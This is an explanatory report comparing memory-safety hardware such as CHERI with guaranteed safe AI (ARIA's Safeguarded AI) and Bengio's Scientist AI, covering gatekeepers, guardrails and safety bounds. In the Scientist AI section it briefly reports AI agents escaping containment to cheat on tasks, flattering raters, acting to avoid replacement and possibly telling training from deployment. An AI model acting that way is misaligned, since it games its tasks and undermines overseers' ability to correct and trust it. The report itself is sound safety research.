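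After Apple fixed the flaws in macOS 26.6, *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026) gave details of the two bugs. The attack works only for someone who can already run a program on the computer, and Calif demonstrated it on a Mac, where an attacker faces fewer barriers than on an iPhone. But Apple's stated aim was to make such exploits immensely more expensive, and three specialists with a good model developed this one in less than a week.

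The protection did better against the attacks that criminals were using. Two exploit kits, Coruna and DarkSword, turned up in mass attacks on iPhone users in 2026, and Calif reports that, according to Apple's research, Memory Integrity Enforcement disrupts both. A later write-up by Calif (2026) covers an iOS bug that attackers were exploiting by September, possibly through WhatsApp messages that the victim did not have to open. That alone does not show that tagging failed, because older iPhones lack it.

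All this is what one would expect of a probabilistic protection. Memory tagging makes most attacks harder and stops many outright, but a skilled team with the right bugs can get through. In its CHERI specification, RISC-V International (2024) explicitly rejects short random numbers as a basis for protection. CHERI has not faced a comparable test, because hardly anyone owns a CHERI device worth attacking.

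### Is demand turning?

Supporters of CHERI argue that the third part of the waiting problem, the lack of demand from buyers, is changing. They cite new European law and AI.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for almost all products with digital elements sold in the Union. Since September 2026 manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and most other duties apply from December 2027. Today's Startup News reports that SCI designed its chip to help customers meet many of the reporting requirements. The link is plausible, because a chip that stops attackers from exploiting memory errors would spare manufacturers some of the reporting, publicity and repairs that follow, and some of the security updates that makers of long-lived devices will have to supply for years.

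But the Act does not require memory-safe hardware. A manufacturer can comply with an ordinary processor, careful development and regular patches, or with tagging where it is available. The law makes insecurity more expensive, and companies will look for the cheapest way to reduce that cost. In 2024, DSIT suggested the more direct step of recommending or requiring memory safety in government purchasing. That would create customers for CHERI, although how many would depend on whether the rules also accepted cheaper protections.

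The argument from AI is stronger on the technical side. Writing for the CHERI Alliance in *The leading Root-of-Trust now integrates CHERI security technology*, Finney says that AI makes vulnerabilities easier to find, understand and possibly exploit at scale, so it becomes more important to limit the damage each one can do. Calif's exploit supports this, as do the 38 flaws the company reported to Apple between March and late July 2026. If bugs become easy to find, a defence that stops a whole class of them gains value compared with one that makes each attack less likely to work.

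iVerify, a company that sells phone security, doubts that attackers have gained that much yet. The techniques for turning a bug into an exploit on iPhones are mostly private, so iVerify thinks AI has made flaws easier to find but not yet easier to exploit, at least for people who rely on public knowledge. Calif's experience is partly consistent with that, since the humans on the team supplied the hardest step. It also suggests that the gap between finding a flaw and exploiting it is small for people who know those techniques.

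AI also helps defenders, as Google's mass patching of Chrome shows, and this may affect CHERI's sales more than AI's help to attackers does. Easier patching gives makers of products that update themselves every few weeks a reason to keep the old design. The case for new hardware is stronger for devices that owners rarely update, such as industrial controllers and network equipment. These are roughly the markets that DSIT expected CHERI to reach first.

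One of the more convincing signs of demand for CHERI comes from OpenTitan, an open design for a root of trust, the component that holds a device's keys and checks its software at start-up. lowRISC has announced that the next version, Earl Grey 2, will support CHERI through the CHERIoT version of Ibex. CHERI will be optional even on this security chip, so existing users can keep their conventional memory protection and old code, and only those who choose CHERI will have to adapt their software.

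## Guaranteed safe AI

CHERI's designers can state exactly which memory accesses a program may make, so a processor can check every one. Guaranteed safe AI would extend this kind of guarantee to an AI system's effects on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their group of 17 includes Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. Several members had already published proposals that fit the definition.

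Proponents of guaranteed safe AI start from the limits of testing. Testers spent months on ChatGPT before its release, yet users got round its safety measures within a day. A test can reveal a failure, but passing it doesn't show that no failures remain, especially if someone is looking for them. Proponents want to improve on this by following the example of bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

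### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and should err on the side of caution.

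One proposed use of guaranteed safe AI is translating programs from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to lack certain kinds of security hole. The world model only has to describe the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. Another proposed use is diagnosing diseases, which would require a world model of the human body.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways to build each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

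| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned source of causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Tests with randomised details |
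| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logical rules that rely on neural networks to recognise some human concepts | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI wrote and people audited part by part | The same search, guided by the AI's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
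| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The columns are separate scales, so level 4 is very demanding for a world model but not for a verifier. Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The best automated evaluations of 2024 were at level 3.

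Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers, whose surroundings they know well. For an AI that deals with people or the economy, developers would probably have to learn the model from data, and learned models often make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. One remedy is to keep many candidate models and weight each by how well it explains the data, which is the idea behind Bengio's Scientist AI. A single system can also combine models of different rigor, for instance a rigorous model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

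### Proving the network or checking its outputs

A verifier can prove a property of a neural network, or it can check each output the network proposes. A proof about the network covers every input it might receive and stays valid until the weights change. Researchers have produced such proofs for some kinds of network, but the proofs are hard to find for large models, whose weights nobody designed individually.

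Checking outputs avoids this difficulty. The AI proposes a program, a plan or a machine setting, together with a proof that this particular proposal is safe. A checking program passes the proposal on only if the proof is correct. The network can be opaque and even untrustworthy, because a false proof fails the check. People don't need to understand the proof, but they have to trust the checking program, which can be as short as a few hundred lines.

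Each proposal needs its own proof, however, and must be precise enough to prove something about. A valve setting or a computer program is precise enough, but advice in a conversation usually isn't, because its effects depend on what the listener does with it. Blocking an output can also be dangerous, since a self-driving car can't just stop steering. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a simpler, trustworthy backup controller that can take over and bring the system to a safe state.

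### What a one-in-a-million guarantee is worth

Suppose a neural network controls the outflow valve of a reservoir, and the only harm in the specification is an overflow. The world model gives the probability of every possible inflow in the next minute. One way to prove a limit on the risk is to find a function B that assigns a number to each state of the reservoir and meets three conditions:

- B is never negative.
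- B is at least 1 whenever the reservoir overflows.
- From any state short of an overflow, the average value of B one minute later is no higher than its value now.

Suppose B starts at 0.000001 and the clock stops at the first overflow. The average of B can't rise, so it never exceeds 0.000001. If the probability of an overflow were p, overflows would contribute at least p × 1 to that average, so p is at most one in a million. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), a plan for a British research programme, includes functions of this kind among the certificates it describes. An AI can do the difficult work of finding the function, which is much easier to check.

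All of this happens inside the world model. Now suppose that model and reality can differ by 1% in total variation, which is the largest gap between the two in the probability of any event:

TV = max over all events A of |P_real(A) − P_model(A)|.

An overflow is one such event, so

P_real(overflow) ≤ P_model(overflow) + TV ≤ 0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001.

The real guarantee is that the risk is at most about 1%, which is ten thousand times weaker than the proved guarantee. The true risk may be far lower, but the proof can't show that, because storms that the model leaves out could account for the whole difference. A better proof would not help, since the limit would still be about 1% even if the risk inside the model were zero.

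Errors also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues state that if a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The reservoir goes through 1,440 steps in a day, so an error rate of one in 100,000 leaves up to a 1.4% chance that the guarantee fails on a given day. Testing is a slow way to rule out such rare errors. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure has a probability below one in a million takes about three million independent trials without a failure.

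A cautious world model can partly solve this problem. It could allow any inflow up to a physical maximum, and the proof would have to cover them all. The guarantee then holds in full as long as the real inflow stays within that range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the same way, with a set of possible behaviours for each person instead of a prediction. They would also monitor the system while it runs and switch to the backup if observations contradict the model. But the more the model allows to happen, the fewer actions the verifier can approve, which makes the system less useful. For example, a car that had to be safe whatever pedestrians did might never be allowed to move.

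### Provably compliant hardware

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building the checks into chips and machines. They regard proof as the only guaranteed way to control an AI more intelligent than people, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible.

Their scheme starts with proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Provably compliant hardware, such as a GPU (the kind of chip that runs most AI models), would run code only after checking that its proof was valid. They also propose "provable contracts", which would extend the check to physical actions. A drone could take off or a DNA synthesiser could make a sequence only after secure hardware had confirmed that the action met its specification. Higher-level contracts would control changes to the rules, for example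 through a voting procedure.

They illustrate this with a terrorist group that uses AI to design and spread a virus. The design software would produce only molecules proved safe for humans, the data centre would run only certified programs, and the synthesiser and drones would require their own proofs. Any one of these checks could stop the attack.

Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that most powerful AI systems in use would not be neural networks, whose inner workings seem too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI tools would rewrite these as ordinary code with proofs. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described what he called a toy example. An automated tool analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote a Python program that did the same. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for verified programs, to prove that the algorithm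 adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training set. They could check the program against an exact definition of addition, but most tasks people give language models have no exact definition.

This version would require a bigger redesign than CHERI. A CHERI chip still runs old programs, but a provably compliant GPU would reject all existing AI software. The hardware would also have to withstand tampering by its owner, who might want to run forbidden code, while CHERI's designers leave physical attacks out of scope. The scheme would also need a global standard binding every maker of sufficiently powerful chips. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to drug approval, with the hardware enforcing it. But GPUs already in use would still run unproved code, and one manufacturer outside the scheme could supply everyone who wanted to avoid it.

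Some parts of guaranteed safe AI would be useful on their own. Dalrymple and colleagues mention computers that provably nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed and at first directed. Ammann, who runs it now, says the original plan in early 2024 was to show that leading AI models could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks what the AI proposes.

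The work had three parts:

- **Tools.** Mathematicians and computer scientists would create languages for world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects. A further £14.2 million was meant for the software platform and its user interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.
- **Machine learning.** ARIA offered a single £18 million grant to a non-profit organisation that would develop the AI itself.
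- **Applications.** Teams would try out the gatekeeper on problems such as running energy networks and designing clinical trials. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) put the number of teams at nine.

ARIA abandoned the machine-learning grant in autumn 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been better than expected, that many of the abilities the grant was supposed to develop would probably arrive anyway, and that ARIA would more likely than not have rejected all the applicants. The £18 million went to the tools instead.

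ARIA then dropped the second round of applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had relied on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, which proved false. A safe way to use powerful AI reduces the danger much less if anyone can use similar models without it. In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

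The programme now aims to build an open-source toolkit that lets large numbers of AI agents write software and prove it correct. Its first field is cybersecurity. Dalrymple suggested demonstrating the toolkit with a verified firewall for power grids and water systems, whose internal connections increasingly run over the internet. ARIA is providing £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects, on subjects ranging from the containment of AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices.

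By December 2026 the programme had produced theory and preparatory studies, but not the general-purpose gatekeeper originally planned. ARIA listed at least seven of the theory projects as closed. One applications team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. ARIA said it was still building and testing the toolkit, and the programme runs until the end of 2027.

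ARIA first set out to redesign how people use powerful AI, but its later approach is closer to an add-on. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a 2026 letter inviting applications, Ammann asks for verified components that operators can fit to existing networks. An operator who installs one is safer immediately, whatever AI companies do.

### Can anyone specify harm or model biology?

The most common objection is that the real world is too complicated for proofs. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions, down to the state of particular people and places. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says one group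 of proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

The example of a DNA synthesiser shows how much depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues count a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easier goals. That is plausible if the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, but a list gives no protection against a pathogen that isn't on it. To exclude everything harmful, the world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that physics alone isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

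Harm is hard to define even when its causes are understood. People disagree about borderline cases, and a measurable substitute for harm may stop working once an AI optimises for it. For example, a hospital AI told to minimise recorded complications might find ways to keep them out of the records.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that specifications can be narrow, and that a rule for a whole system is often easier to write than rules for its parts. For example, engineers can require that a car doesn't hit anyone without defining mathematically what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. They add that AI could propose specifications and look for cases where two candidates conflict. These are good answers for machines with limited jobs, but they don't produce a specification for a general assistant.

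They reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes these explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. This is a real advantage, but it doesn't make the assumptions more accurate, and the reservoir example shows that their accuracy limits the guarantee.

They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, this would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. That may be true, but such a model might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody could audit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and understandable.

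In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replied to Dickson that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design systems that are easy to verify. That works for programs and chips, and CHERI's proofs are an example. It can't work for the people and cells that an AI affects, because no engineer designed them.

### Proofs have become cheap, specifications have not

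For decades the obvious objection to formal verification was that it took too much work. Ammann's letter gives the example of seL4, a verified operating-system core of 9,300 lines that took about 27 person-years. At that rate, nobody could verify the software of a power grid, let alone every plan an AI proposes.

AI has removed much of this objection. Ammann notes that in 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof performed at silver-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AI can also write verified software. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark with more than 12,000 specifications, on which general-purpose models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In 2026 a team used AI with no special training in theorem proving to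 translate the compression library zlib into Lean, and proved that compressing and then decompressing a file always returns the original.

In all these cases the AI had an exact statement to prove. An Olympiad problem has a precise wording, and the property of zlib fits in one sentence, though even that sentence doesn't cover what the program does with a damaged file. No comparably precise statement exists for "this plan will not harm anyone".

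When proofs are easy to produce, the risk therefore moves to the specification and the world model, which people have to check. Ammann's plan includes tools that would help by pointing out hidden assumptions and unusual cases. The plan also raises a practical problem that better theorem proving won't solve. A regulator or customer who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system actually in use.

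The FAR.AI speaker likes the idea of using AI to write verified tools, but thinks they would be uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues are more hopeful because much of the work has to be done only once. After researchers have written a good specification and built the tools, checking the next AI system against it should take much less effort, whereas thorough testing has to start again with each new model. That argument is strongest for jobs that stay the same from one model to the next, such as controlling a power grid. A general assistant does new kinds of work all the time, and each may need a new specification.

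### Answers to the six questions

1. **What does it guarantee, and on what assumptions?** It guarantees a limit on the probability of a specified harm, provided the world model is accurate or cautious enough. That can be a strong guarantee for software and well-understood machines. Where people or biology are involved, errors in the model will often matter more than the proved risk.

2. **What must people replace?** If a verifier checks outputs, developers can keep their networks and training methods, but they must replace open-ended use with tasks that have a formal specification. Tegmark and Omohundro would also replace most deployed networks and the chips that run them.

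3. **What does it cost to run?** Nobody has built a general-purpose version, so there is no overall figure comparable to CHERI's slowdown. Checking a proof is cheap, but the AI needs computing time to find one for each proposal. The larger cost may be the safe and useful actions that the verifier rejects because it can't prove them safe.

4. **Does existing work still run?** An existing model can write the proposals and proofs. Chatbots and agents with free access to a browser or command line could not continue in their present form, because most of what they do has no specification.

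5. **Does the first adopter gain if nobody else follows?** The buyer of a verified firewall does. An AI company that put a gatekeeper in front of its general assistant would probably lose customers to less restricted rivals, although it might win some who can't use AI without a guarantee, such as grid operators. Provably compliant GPUs would do little to control AI unless nearly all chip makers adopted them.

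6. **Who pays?** British taxpayers are paying for ARIA's tools, which will be open source. AI companies may find them useful for training, because a proof checker is harder to fool than a set of software tests. For each new use, somebody still has to pay experts to write the specification and the world model, and that will probably be the company that wants the guarantee.

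## Scientist AI

Scientist AI would estimate how likely statements are to be true, including statements about the effects of an action, without preferring any outcome. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build it. LawZero would change how developers train the neural network so that it never acquires goals, whereas guaranteed safe AI mostly leaves the network as it is and checks its outputs.

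In September 2026, after AI agents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* traced the problem to the two main stages of training. In pretraining, models imitate text written by people with goals, so they reproduce patterns of pursuing goals. Reinforcement learning then teaches models to flatter if raters prefer flattery to the truth. Models can also develop goals that training doesn't directly reward. For example, staying in operation helps with almost any task, so a model trained to complete tasks may behave as if it wanted to avoid replacement. Bengio expects such behaviour to become more severe as models improve, unless developers change how they train them.

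### Separating claims from facts

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design and a mathematical argument for its safety. Software would first rewrite every source in the training data as statements that are either true or false. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven theorems could be stated as facts. Almost everything else would be recorded as something that somebody said, with the source and date.

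For example, a web page's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward is rewritten as a statement that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ made this claim in 2025. That statement is true even though the claim is false. The same rewriting turns "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, into "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'", which can be either. The predictor can then learn from human writing by explaining why people wrote it, without learning to imitate it.

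So far this step has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm. The Flat Earth page is an easy case. A medical article is harder because it mixes measurements with interpretation, and some published measurements are wrong or invented. The rewriting software would have to sort such material reliably across much of what people have written. Bengio and colleagues propose that it treat a source as a claim by default, and they expect occasional errors.

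### The predictor and the explainer

The predictor is a neural network that learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability a statement should have after one combines some starting beliefs with all the evidence. In symbols, with P₀ for the starting beliefs and D for the rewritten data, the target for a statement y in a context x is

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D).

The prior covers every causal model of the world that can be written as a program, and it favours shorter programs. Nobody can compute the resulting posterior exactly, so the predictor approximates it as closely as its available compute allows.

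A small example shows why the separation of claims from facts matters. Suppose 10% of a company's candidate drugs work. The company announces success for 95% of the drugs that work, but also for 40% of those that don't. After an announcement, the probability that the drug works is

0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.40) ≈ 21%.

A model that imitates company announcements would learn to write that the drug works. A good predictor would answer 21%.

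The data usually record that such a claim was announced, but not whether it is true. LawZero's design therefore adds an explainer, a second learned component that proposes hidden causes for each record. For a claim, one proposed cause must always be that the claim is true. Another might be that the company needed good news for its investors. The predictor gives each proposed cause a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities until they fit the records as a whole. If the drug works, that fact also helps explain later trials, hospital purchases and patients' reports, whereas a separate story about each author's motives would explain less.

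When somebody asks a difficult question, the explainer can also generate several sets of relevant statements, such as the steps of a possible proof. The predictor estimates how likely each is to be true, and the system averages the resulting answers. People can read these statements to see how the system reached its estimate.

### Code that acts through a guardrail

The predictor takes no actions. Ordinary program code around it, called the scaffold, receives questions, uses tools and releases answers. Before it releases an answer, a guardrail obtains two estimates from the predictor: the odds of a specified harm if the system gives the answer, and the odds if it stays silent. It withholds the answer if

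log(odds of harm with the answer) − log(odds of harm without it) ≥ α.

With α = log 1.05, for instance, the guardrail would block any answer that raised the odds of harm by 5% or more. This rule assumes that giving no answer is safe. If the system controls something that has to keep working, designers need a safe fallback action, just as a guaranteed safe AI system needs a backup controller.

An answer can also change what it predicts. A forecast that a bank has a 2% chance of failing might keep customers calm, while a forecast of 90% might start a run on the bank, and either could prove accurate. If the predictor learned to choose between these forecasts, it would be influencing events. Bengio and colleagues give the choice to the scaffold, which must follow rules people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm.

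### Which training the design forbids

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) centres its safety case on consequence invariance, the requirement that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. Training can penalise a forecast because it differs from the posterior, but not because people reacted badly to it.

The requirement excludes much of the reinforcement learning that AI companies use. It rules out training on human approval, because approval is an effect of the answer. It also rules out training an agent on whether it completes tasks in the world. Developers could not release several versions of the predictor and keep the one with the smallest forecasting error, because a predictor can also reduce its error by making the world easier to predict. Nor could a company choose its next model based on which one customers liked best.

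Some learning from success is still possible. A component that chooses searches or other tool calls may learn which ones are useful, as long as usefulness is judged by whether they bring the predictor closer to the posterior on fixed data. Developers may also record what happens after a release and add it to the data for a later training run.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. Training must treat a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike, where relabelling changes the future but leaves the past and all starting probabilities unchanged. Swapping heads and tails for every future coin toss is one such relabelling. In one example, the system's forecasts can push a value round a circle from a random starting point. All positions are interchangeable, so a predictor with this symmetry can't drive the value towards a particular one.

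The protection is weaker where the future is less symmetrical. If the value moves along a line instead, swapping left and right leaves the midpoint unchanged, so a predictor could still pull the value towards the midpoint. Most outcomes that worry people are not neatly interchangeable with others. For example, a future in which people can switch off an AI system has no obvious mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not analysed how many useful symmetries exist in the real world, and that the property is hard to test from a model's behaviour.

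### The bound on dangerous predictors

Even honest training might accidentally produce a predictor that hides risks. The main theorem of July 2026 limits the chance of this at every step of training:

P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail, rather than never answering, would raise the odds of a chosen harm by more than a limit the designers set. The two terms on the right depend on the loss, which measures how far a predictor is from the posterior. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into narrow bands of similar loss.

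- **R_shell** is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are still random.
- **C_bad** is the most by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band.

The proof is short. At any point in training, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all the bands can't be higher. Everything therefore depends on the size of the two numbers. With invented values, the bound looks like this:

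| R_shell | C_bad | Limit on the chance of a dangerous predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 10 | One in 100 million |
| One in a billion | 1 million | One in 1,000 |
| One in a billion | 1 billion | 100%, so no information |
| One in 100 | 100 | 100%, so no information |

The bound is useless when C_bad is at least 1/R_shell, so rarity before training is not enough by itself. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, but training finds them because it rewards accuracy. Comparing predictors with similar loss removes this effect, and C_bad covers anything else that might lead training towards the dangerous ones.

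### How small are the two numbers?

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot severely harm 100 initially healthy users, it might have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each user. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be

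0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

R_shell comes out so small mainly because the calculation assumes that errors are independent. But neural networks tend to treat similar inputs alike, and a predictor that misjudges one kind of gradual manipulation might misjudge it in every conversation. If a single blind spot caused all 10,000 errors and 1% of predictors had it, R_shell would be at least 1%, and a C_bad of 100 would make the bound useless. Bengio and colleagues point out that their theorem does not assume independence, but without that assumption they need another reason to think that R_shell is small.

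They offer a geometric argument. In simplified notation, the limit for a single band is e^(K − S). S measures how rare the dangerous patterns are, and K covers everything that could make them more common, including accidental links between danger and features that affect training. If S were 50 and K were 20, the limit would be about one in 10 trillion. If K were also 50, it would be 100%. They expect S to grow with the huge number of questions a predictor can answer, and K to grow only with the much smaller number of errors that a particular harm requires. However, S could fall sharply if dangerous errors hardly affected the loss, because many predictors could then make those errors and stay in the same band.

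Nobody can currently calculate R_shell or C_bad directly. Almost no random network falls into a low-loss band, so researchers can't draw a sample there and count. They could still train predictors from many random starts and search for dangerous ones with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

The argument for a small C_bad rests on consequence invariance. If training contains no signal about the effects of answers, it does not directly favour dangerous predictors. This is plausible, and it is an advantage over training that rewards outcomes. However, the argument does not show how strongly training might favour dangerous predictors by accident.

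### What the safety case assumes and leaves out

The argument depends on the two terms being small, the rewriting step working, and the predictor learning what factual statements mean, even in fields where it mostly sees claims. The starting beliefs and the data must also be neutral. If somebody chose the data to make the posterior itself harmful, accurate training would reproduce the problem.

The theorem also measures danger by the ideal posterior rather than by what would really happen. If the data contain too little about a new hazard, the posterior may give it a low probability, and a predictor that does the same will count as safe. Errors in the world model limit guaranteed safe AI in much the same way.

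Another assumption is needed because the guardrail checks one answer at a time, and small risks can add up. Suppose 1,000 answers each raise the odds of harm by 1% and their effects multiply. Each answer would pass the 5% threshold, but together they would raise the odds by a factor of about 21,000 (1.01^1,000). Bengio and colleagues say that designers must check or assume that the whole series of answers stays within the limit, for example by giving the system a total risk budget.

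They leave several dangers outside the safety case:

- people who deliberately use an honest predictor to cause harm
- honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power and form no coordinated pattern
- agents that somebody builds on top of the predictor
- inputs designed to deceive it, including hidden instructions in documents
- several predictors that interact with one another.

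Designers also have to decide what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues call this a very difficult question and don't try to settle it. They think an imperfect definition can still be useful, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, not the training of the predictor.

### Could goals or knowledge stay hidden?

One objection is that goals could emerge without any reward for them. A network trained to predict well might contain a process that pursues a goal, or it might learn to influence the world so that its predictions come true. LawZero's answer to the second worry is fairly convincing. Each training run uses a fixed dataset, so changing the future can't improve the predictor's score. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a plan over time.

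The answer to the first worry is weaker. Bengio and colleagues argue that a perfect copy of the posterior would have no goals, although it could contain accurate models of people who do. An imperfect copy with a hidden aim would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way, and they expect such predictors to be rare. Whether they are rare depends on R_shell and C_bad, which nobody has measured.

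A model may also hold information that its answers don't reveal. The explainer is supposed to reduce this risk because it has to put its reasoning into statements that people can read and the predictor can assess. If the reasons don't support the conclusion, the probabilities will be inconsistent and the loss will be higher. But a network may also represent things that it never turns into words. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they solve only part of the problem, but claim that their theorem doesn't need a full solution because a dangerous hidden process would still have to produce the coordinated errors.

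### Can a predictor do science without acting?

Scientists learn a great deal by running experiments, and observations alone often can't show which of two events caused the other. A system that only reads might therefore fall behind one that runs experiments. Bengio and colleagues reply that people or the scaffold can run them and add the results to the predictor's data. The predictor would also learn from records of past experiments. This approach keeps the abilities that science needs, but it may be slower than an agent that designs an experiment, sees the result and immediately tries another.

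A program could turn the predictor into an agent by listing possible actions, asking the predictor which is most likely to achieve a goal, carrying it out and repeating. A better predictor would make a better agent, and commercial demand for agents gives people a reason to build one. Bengio and colleagues allow for systems that act, including ones that combine the predictor with an untrusted agent. They argue that the goals would then be in code that people can inspect rather than hidden in a network's weights.

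That is a benefit when the operator is careful, but somebody with a copy of the predictor could remove the guardrail and write a harmful goal into the code. LawZero is working on agentic extensions, so the boundary between the predictor and the system around it will also matter in its own products.

### Little experimental evidence so far

The safety paper reports no experiment with a trained Scientist AI predictor. The only experimental paper among the three described in LawZero's *Research* studies ordinary language models. The researchers switched off some of a model's internal signals, or added random noise to them, while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy.

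Developers use similar disturbances in training, so a model that noticed them might be able to tell training from normal use and behave differently. The result supports LawZero's concerns about current models, but it is not evidence that Scientist AI would avoid the problem.

Bengio and colleagues propose more direct tests. Researchers could ask the predictor whether a claim is true and whether a particular person would make it, and check that it keeps the two questions apart. They could also rephrase or translate questions and look for contradictory answers. Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting an existing language model to the new data and training objective as an early experiment, but a full version of the predictor would have to be trained from scratch, which would be expensive.

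### The cost of giving up rewards for outcomes

The paper supports a narrower claim than LawZero's statement that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. In principle, a predictor that comes close to its target would keep the information an ordinary language model uses to predict text, while using the same kind of network, data and computing power. Bengio and colleagues have not tested this, and predicting text well is only part of what makes today's models useful.

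Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on an index of many benchmarks began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning. This timing suggests that giving up much of reinforcement learning could slow capability progress considerably, though it does not prove that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration.

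Scientist AI might recover some of the lost performance through its explainer, which would do part of what reasoning does in current models. The losses would probably be greatest in long tasks such as writing and testing a large program, where an agent learns from the results of its own actions. The design also needs extra computing power to run, because the guardrail makes at least two harm estimates for each answer and the explainer may need many samples for each estimate.

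The gap could matter even if Scientist AI only supervised other models. To identify a harmful plan by a stronger model, it has to predict what the plan would do. If it blocked plans when it was highly uncertain, it could block the harmful plan, but it would also block many useful ones.

### Public funding and a first use as a guardrail

LawZero began with US$30 million and 15 employees, and Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A Gates Foundation grant later helped bring the total above US$35 million (The Logic, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*). According to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, the Canadian government signed a letter of intent in February 2026 to support LawZero, which wanted to grow to more than 200 people (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*).

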